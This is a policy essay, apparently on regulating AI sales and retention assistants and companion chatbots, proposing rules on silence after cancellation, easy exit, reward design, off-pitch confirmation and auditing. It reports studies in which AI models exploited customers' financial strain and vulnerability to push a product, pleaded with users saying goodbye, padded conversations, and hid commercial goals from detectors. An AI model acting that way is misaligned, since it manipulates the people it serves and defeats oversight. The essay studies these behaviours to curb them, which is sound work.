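In Australia, a doorstep seller must stay away for at least 30 days after a householder asks him to leave. This rule is the main precedent for requiring silence. Thirty days also seems reasonable after someone cancels a subscription. Sellers should leave a buyer alone until her withdrawal period ends, and a companion chatbot should wait until the user returns. Nobody seems to have tested how long the silence should last, so these periods are judgements.

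The company could still answer questions, confirm a cancellation and send one neutral notice of a deadline. It would have to reply in the channel the person used, so it couldn't answer a chat message with a phone call, which is harder to end.

An assistant limited to one reply can still prolong the conversation. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) classifies wordy answers and excessive follow-up questions as "interaction padding" because they extend a conversation unnecessarily. If the assistant ends its reply with "What made you change your mind?", a polite customer will write back and restart the exchange. The one permitted reply should therefore ask only what the company needs to know to carry out the customer's request.

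### A way out that works

New York already requires cancelling to be as easy as signing up. According to Stanciuc, the Digital Fairness Act proposal would put a termination button on every online subscription and preserve the right to reach a human. ECC-Net wants people to be able to cancel in two or three clicks and cites existing practice in Germany and France.

A company could satisfy a rule of equal ease by hiding both routes, so the rule also needs a maximum, such as three clicks or one typed message. A customer's software should be able to use the same route. In about August 2026, a US appeals court lifted a preliminary order that Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). On the evidence before it, the court held that under the federal computer fraud law, the user who directs the agent is the one accessing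 Amazon's systems. The ruling concerns shopping and came at an early stage of the case, but it weakens the argument that a customer's agent is an intruder.

### What companies train and reward

Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that manipulative design follows predictably from business models that depend on engagement. If so, banning phrases one by one will leave the cause in place. Rule 5 would cover the model's training, the bonuses of the staff who manage it and fees such as the one Sierra charges for "a saved cancellation".

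Jiang and colleagues offer some evidence that rewards matter. Nine open models pushed an option in 54.1% of replies when they were simply told to promote it. This rose to 69.3% when the prompt also promised 100 points for success and told the model to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared. The models also exploited financial strain more with the second prompt. But that prompt added two things at once, so the test can't isolate the effect of the points. The points were also only words in a prompt, so the test can't show what rewards do in training.

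The rule has little legal precedent. Anthropic's published ban on maximising engagement is voluntary, and BEUC's call for "fairness by design and by default" doesn't specify a training target. The rule's practical weakness is that a company may need months to learn that a customer regrets staying, though it learns within seconds that she stayed.

### Confirmation away from the pitch

Australia's proposed opt-in model is the main precedent for the last rule. The Digital Fairness Act proposal includes a similar rule for smaller sums. Before a free trial became a paid contract, the customer would get a reminder and have to actively accept the change (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU proposal would require consent*).

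The European proposal would also require confirmation for some purchases by AI agents. Users could normally let an agent buy without asking them. But if the agent's provider was paid for proposing a contract or had a conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get confirmation regardless of the user's settings, according to Legal 500. The agent could still ask for confirmation in the same conversation as its recommendation, so this is weaker than confirmation away from a sales pitch.

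"High stakes" needs a definition, which could be any unsolicited sale that costs more than 1,000 dollars, involves a loan or commits the buyer for more than a year. The buyer should have to confirm the purchase, no earlier than the next day, through a service the seller doesn't control. The main drawback is that some buyers who want the product would forget to confirm. One neutral reminder would help some of them, but the evidence on inertia suggests that others still wouldn't confirm.

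### The battery buyer's week

If all six rules applied, the battery buyer's signature on Monday would not bind her. On Tuesday she would get one message with the price, the main terms and two equally visible choices, to confirm the order or let it lapse on Friday. When she asked on Wednesday how to cancel, the assistant would tell her she needn't do anything, because the order would lapse unless she confirmed it. If she mentioned her brother's warning, it could add that the contract includes the wiring and show her the clause. The assistant couldn't mention Monday evening or the garage wall.

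In a place that kept the ordinary cooling-off period, the assistant would instead give her the form, the address and the deadline. If she wrote "Please cancel my contract", the company would cancel it immediately. In its confirmation, the company could mention the wiring and tell her that she could sign again on the same terms until Friday. It would not contact her again unless she wrote back.

The rules could leave her worse off. Suppose her real worry was noise, which she never mentioned, and the battery is almost silent. A persistent assistant might have discovered her worry with a few questions, and she might have been happy with the battery for years.

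### Eight other cases

| Case | The company may | The company may not |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper leaves a basket | Send one email with the items and current price | Claim false shortages or keep writing |
| Subscription is about to renew | Give the date, the price and a cancel link | Link only to the page for staying |
| Subscriber asks to cancel | Cancel, then offer a discount once | Make her answer the offer first |
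| User says goodbye to a companion chatbot | Say goodbye | Plead, or hint at "one more thing" |
| Gambler withdraws winnings | Pay and confirm the payment | Offer a bonus for leaving the money in |
| Patient decides to stop treatment | Explain the risks and alternatives once, and how to return | Treat the decision as forgetfulness or use guilt |
| Donor stops a monthly gift | Stop it, thank the donor and mention a smaller gift once | Blame the donor for what happens next |
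| Buyer is in a withdrawal period | Answer if she calls | Have an AI voice agent call to save the sale |

Three of these cases need stricter or looser treatment than the general rules provide. The rule on order would let a gambling company pay out winnings and send a bonus offer a second later. Because some of its customers gamble compulsively, the silence should start with the payment and no offer should follow. A clinic should be free to try more than once to reach a patient who has gone quiet without saying why. A chatbot must also be allowed to respond when a user who has talked about dying says goodbye.

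In the donor's case, "Your 20 dollars paid for 40 school meals a month" is a fact the donor can check, but many people will feel guilty when they read it. The rule would allow that sentence and forbid "Forty children will go hungry because you left", although both may persuade by making the donor feel guilty.

### Auditing conversations

An auditor can test most of the rules by posing as a customer. De Freitas and colleagues tested companion apps in this way. On Chai, 27 of 200 replies to a goodbye were manipulative, or 13.5%. If those conversations were a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error would be:

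1.96 × √(0.135 × 0.865 ÷ 200) = 0.047

The true rate would then probably be between about 9% and 18% (13.5% plus or minus 4.7 percentage points), which is precise enough to show that the problem is real.

A clean result is harder to interpret. The wellness app Flourish had no manipulative replies in 200. But if its true rate were 1.5%, the chance of finding none would still be:

(1 − 0.015)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

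An app with a million goodbyes a day could pass such an audit and still manipulate nearly 15,000 users daily. The auditor would need to check about 3,000 conversations and find no manipulation to lower the upper limit on the manipulation rate to 0.1%.

These calculations account only for chance. The simulated customers may be calmer or richer than real ones, and a company might recognise the test accounts. An auditor could check for the first problem with a test from Jiang and colleagues, who sent 15 models pairs of messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". When given a sales goal, 12 of the 15 models used disclosed distress or financial strain to support it. Sending the same pairs to a company's assistant could show whether it presses poorer customers harder.

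Software could read far more conversations than people can, though it makes mistakes. Jiang and colleagues trained a detector that could tell exploitative pushes from ordinary sales talk with 83% accuracy when it read both the customer's message and the reply. General-purpose models prompted to make the same distinction reached at most 62%. The trained detector missed more violations when the customer had disclosed a vulnerability, possibly because sympathetic and pressuring replies share many of the same words.

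Even a better detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose that 9% of 1,000 replies break the rule and that the detector correctly classifies 90% of the violations and 90% of the compliant replies. It flags 81 of the 90 violations, but also 91 of the 910 compliant replies. More than half of the flags are wrong, so a person has to check them before a regulator acts.

### What the benchmarks cover

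AI researchers have built benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, for manipulative behaviour in chatbots. *DarkBench* (2025) tests 14 language models for six kinds of dark pattern, including attempts to retain users. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that it found dark patterns in roughly half of the conversations. The prompts were designed to provoke such behaviour, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often ordinary customers encounter it.

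Most safety benchmarks look at one reply at a time, according to *CogManip* (2026), which tests manipulation over several turns. This matters for people having second thoughts, because a single argument for staying may be harmless while the sixth wears them down. Liu's cancellation tests cover a whole process, but they measure how well the customer's agent resists the company, not how hard the company's own agent pushes.

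To check the rule on silence, an auditor has to cancel a real account and watch the inbox for a month, because none of these tests would show whether a company writes again the next morning.

### Comparing the AI with a plain confirmation

A regulator also needs to know how a system affects people, which an audit of its messages doesn't show. To measure this, a company could take 1,000 customers who ask to cancel and randomly assign half to get a plain confirmation and half to talk to the AI first. Because the second group would be treated worse than the first rule permits, the regulator would have to approve the test and guarantee refunds. The figures below are invented.

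| | Plain confirmation | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 500 | 500 |
| Stay at first | 20 | 110 |
| Still there after six months | 15 | 35 |
| Regret how it turned out | 60 | 95 |

At first, 4% of one group stay, compared with 22% of the other. The difference is 18 percentage points, plus or minus 4, so the AI caused roughly 70 to 110 extra people to stay, though nobody can identify them.

This result doesn't prove manipulation, because the AI may have offered a good discount or corrected a common mistake. A third group, in which the AI may use only the facts, offers and reasons that the content rule permits, could help show the difference. If 60 people stayed in that group, permitted messages would explain about 40 of the 90 extra reversals, and the remaining 50 or so would depend on forbidden messages.

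By six months, most of the difference has disappeared. This doesn't necessarily reflect badly on the AI, because some customers may have enjoyed three cheap months and then left as planned. The 35 who remain aren't necessarily happy, because some may have forgotten that they are paying. The company therefore also has to ask about regret.

It should ask all 1,000 customers that question. Asking only those who stayed would compare 110 people whom the AI mostly persuaded with 20 who changed their own minds, and it would leave out anyone who cancelled and regrets it. In the table, the AI group has 35 more people with regrets, a difference of 7 percentage points, plus or minus about 4.5. If many of those who left don't answer the survey, the comparison is much less reliable.

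The same figures show how the system's score could include regret. A company that counts only reversals gives the AI 90 points. If it instead adds a point for each of the 20 extra customers still there after six months and subtracts a point for each of the 35 extra regrets, the score is −15. If each regret subtracts only half a point, the score is 2.5. A regulator would therefore have to set the weight given to regret, because companies would otherwise choose one that suited them.

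### What a regulator needs to see

Transcripts alone often can't show who is responsible for a sales pitch. Jiang and colleagues tested whether a detector could distinguish pitches a company had instructed a model to make from those the model made on its own. When the instructions told the model to hide its goal, the detector did little better than guessing on models it hadn't seen. Training it on several styles of concealment helped a great deal. The researchers also suggest requiring businesses to register their commercial goals so that auditors could look them up.

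A company should keep the full text of each conversation with a departing customer, and record when she first asked to cancel and when the cancellation took effect. It should also record which version of the model and instructions it used, and any score it gave the outcome. Later contacts, complaints and second attempts to cancel should go in the same file. A regulator could then check the first and third rules by computer, without judging any wording.

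Complaints can't replace the other records, because people can't complain about something they haven't noticed. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, participants flagged only 4% of the flattering replies, yet flattery produced the highest rate of compliance.

The records are sensitive, especially those from companion apps. A regulator usually needs only a random sample without names, and the company should delete the rest once the complaint period ends.

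### Does this treat adults like children?

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defined paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty for her own good. Most of the six rules restrict only the company, so the subscriber can still stay, ask for a discount or talk to the chatbot for as long as she likes.

The confirmation rule is different because it delays everyone, including a buyer who has spent months comparing batteries. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (Grossmann, 2026) distinguishes soft paternalism, which guards against hasty or ill-informed choices and leaves the options open, from hard paternalism, which removes options. By that distinction, the rule would be closer to soft paternalism, but a day's delay still burdens people who had already made up their minds.

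Grossmann also tested whether soft rules replace hard ones. Survey participants in the United States set limits for someone who could open up to 25 boxes worth 20 dollars each, one of which would wipe out all the winnings. They did not allow more boxes when the person had a day to think. When participants could impose the waiting day themselves, they added it without relaxing the limit. Lawmakers may behave differently, but the result suggests restrictions accumulate. A law that introduces a confirmation requirement should therefore state which older rule it replaces, such as the cooling-off period for the same sale.

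### Lost discounts

Some customers would miss offers they would have liked. In the example of the service with 700 subscribers who would pay 15 dollars and 300 who would pay 9, suppose the company could make its 9-dollar offer only after customers cancelled, and half of the 300 ignored it. Monthly revenue would fall from 13,200 to 11,850 dollars. The company would still have a good reason to make the offers, because without them it would earn 10,500.

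The other 150 people would lose the service. In the example they lose almost nothing, because the service was worth about 9 dollars to them and would have cost 9. A real customer who valued it at 12 dollars would lose more, though she could still return while the offer stayed open.

### Vague words and clever wording

Businesses could fairly object that they can't tell in advance what counts as guilt. Only one of the six rules, though an important one, depends on such judgements. In Jiang and colleagues' study, two people used a written definition to label 300 replies and agreed on 252. They agreed more often about whether a reply pushed an option than about whether it exploited the customer. A regulator would need to publish many worked examples and start with warnings in borderline cases.

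A company could also disguise a forbidden message by rewording it, but this seems to have a limited effect. When the researchers had another model paraphrase the replies and avoid giveaway phrases such as "since you" and "given your", their detector lost only a little accuracy. It lost much more when the replies exploited a kind of vulnerability that was missing from its training. Auditors would therefore have to keep updating their tests to cover new tactics, which are a bigger threat than new wording.

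According to Sibony and colleagues, the Digital Fairness Act proposal would prohibit any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with its new digital rules. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that a breach of those rules would also be unfair in itself, so an authority wouldn't have to prove its effect on an average consumer. The six rules would need similar provisions. They should also bind anyone who uses the seller's information to contact a person. Otherwise, the battery company could stay silent and let a partner call instead.

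### The burden on small firms

A plumber who answers her own email could easily follow the first four rules, since they mostly require her to cancel promptly and write less. Testing takes more work. At Javo's 6 cents per conversation, 200 test chats would cost 12 dollars, but two people spending three minutes each per transcript would need 20 hours in total. A gym with 300 members could not run an experiment on 1,000 departing customers.

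The duty to test should therefore fall on large companies and on the vendors that supply small ones. Chatbots from outside suppliers already run on more than 10,000 websites, according to work that Jiang and colleagues cite, so a vendor could test a product once and build the limits into it. Jiang and colleagues also found that one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies, whichever instruction it was given. A small business that bought a system like that would have much less to monitor.

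Vendors can't absorb the cost of the confirmation rule, and a few small solar companies that depend on unsolicited visits might close. A legislature could reduce this risk by running the confirmation service itself, free of charge, and having it send the one reminder.
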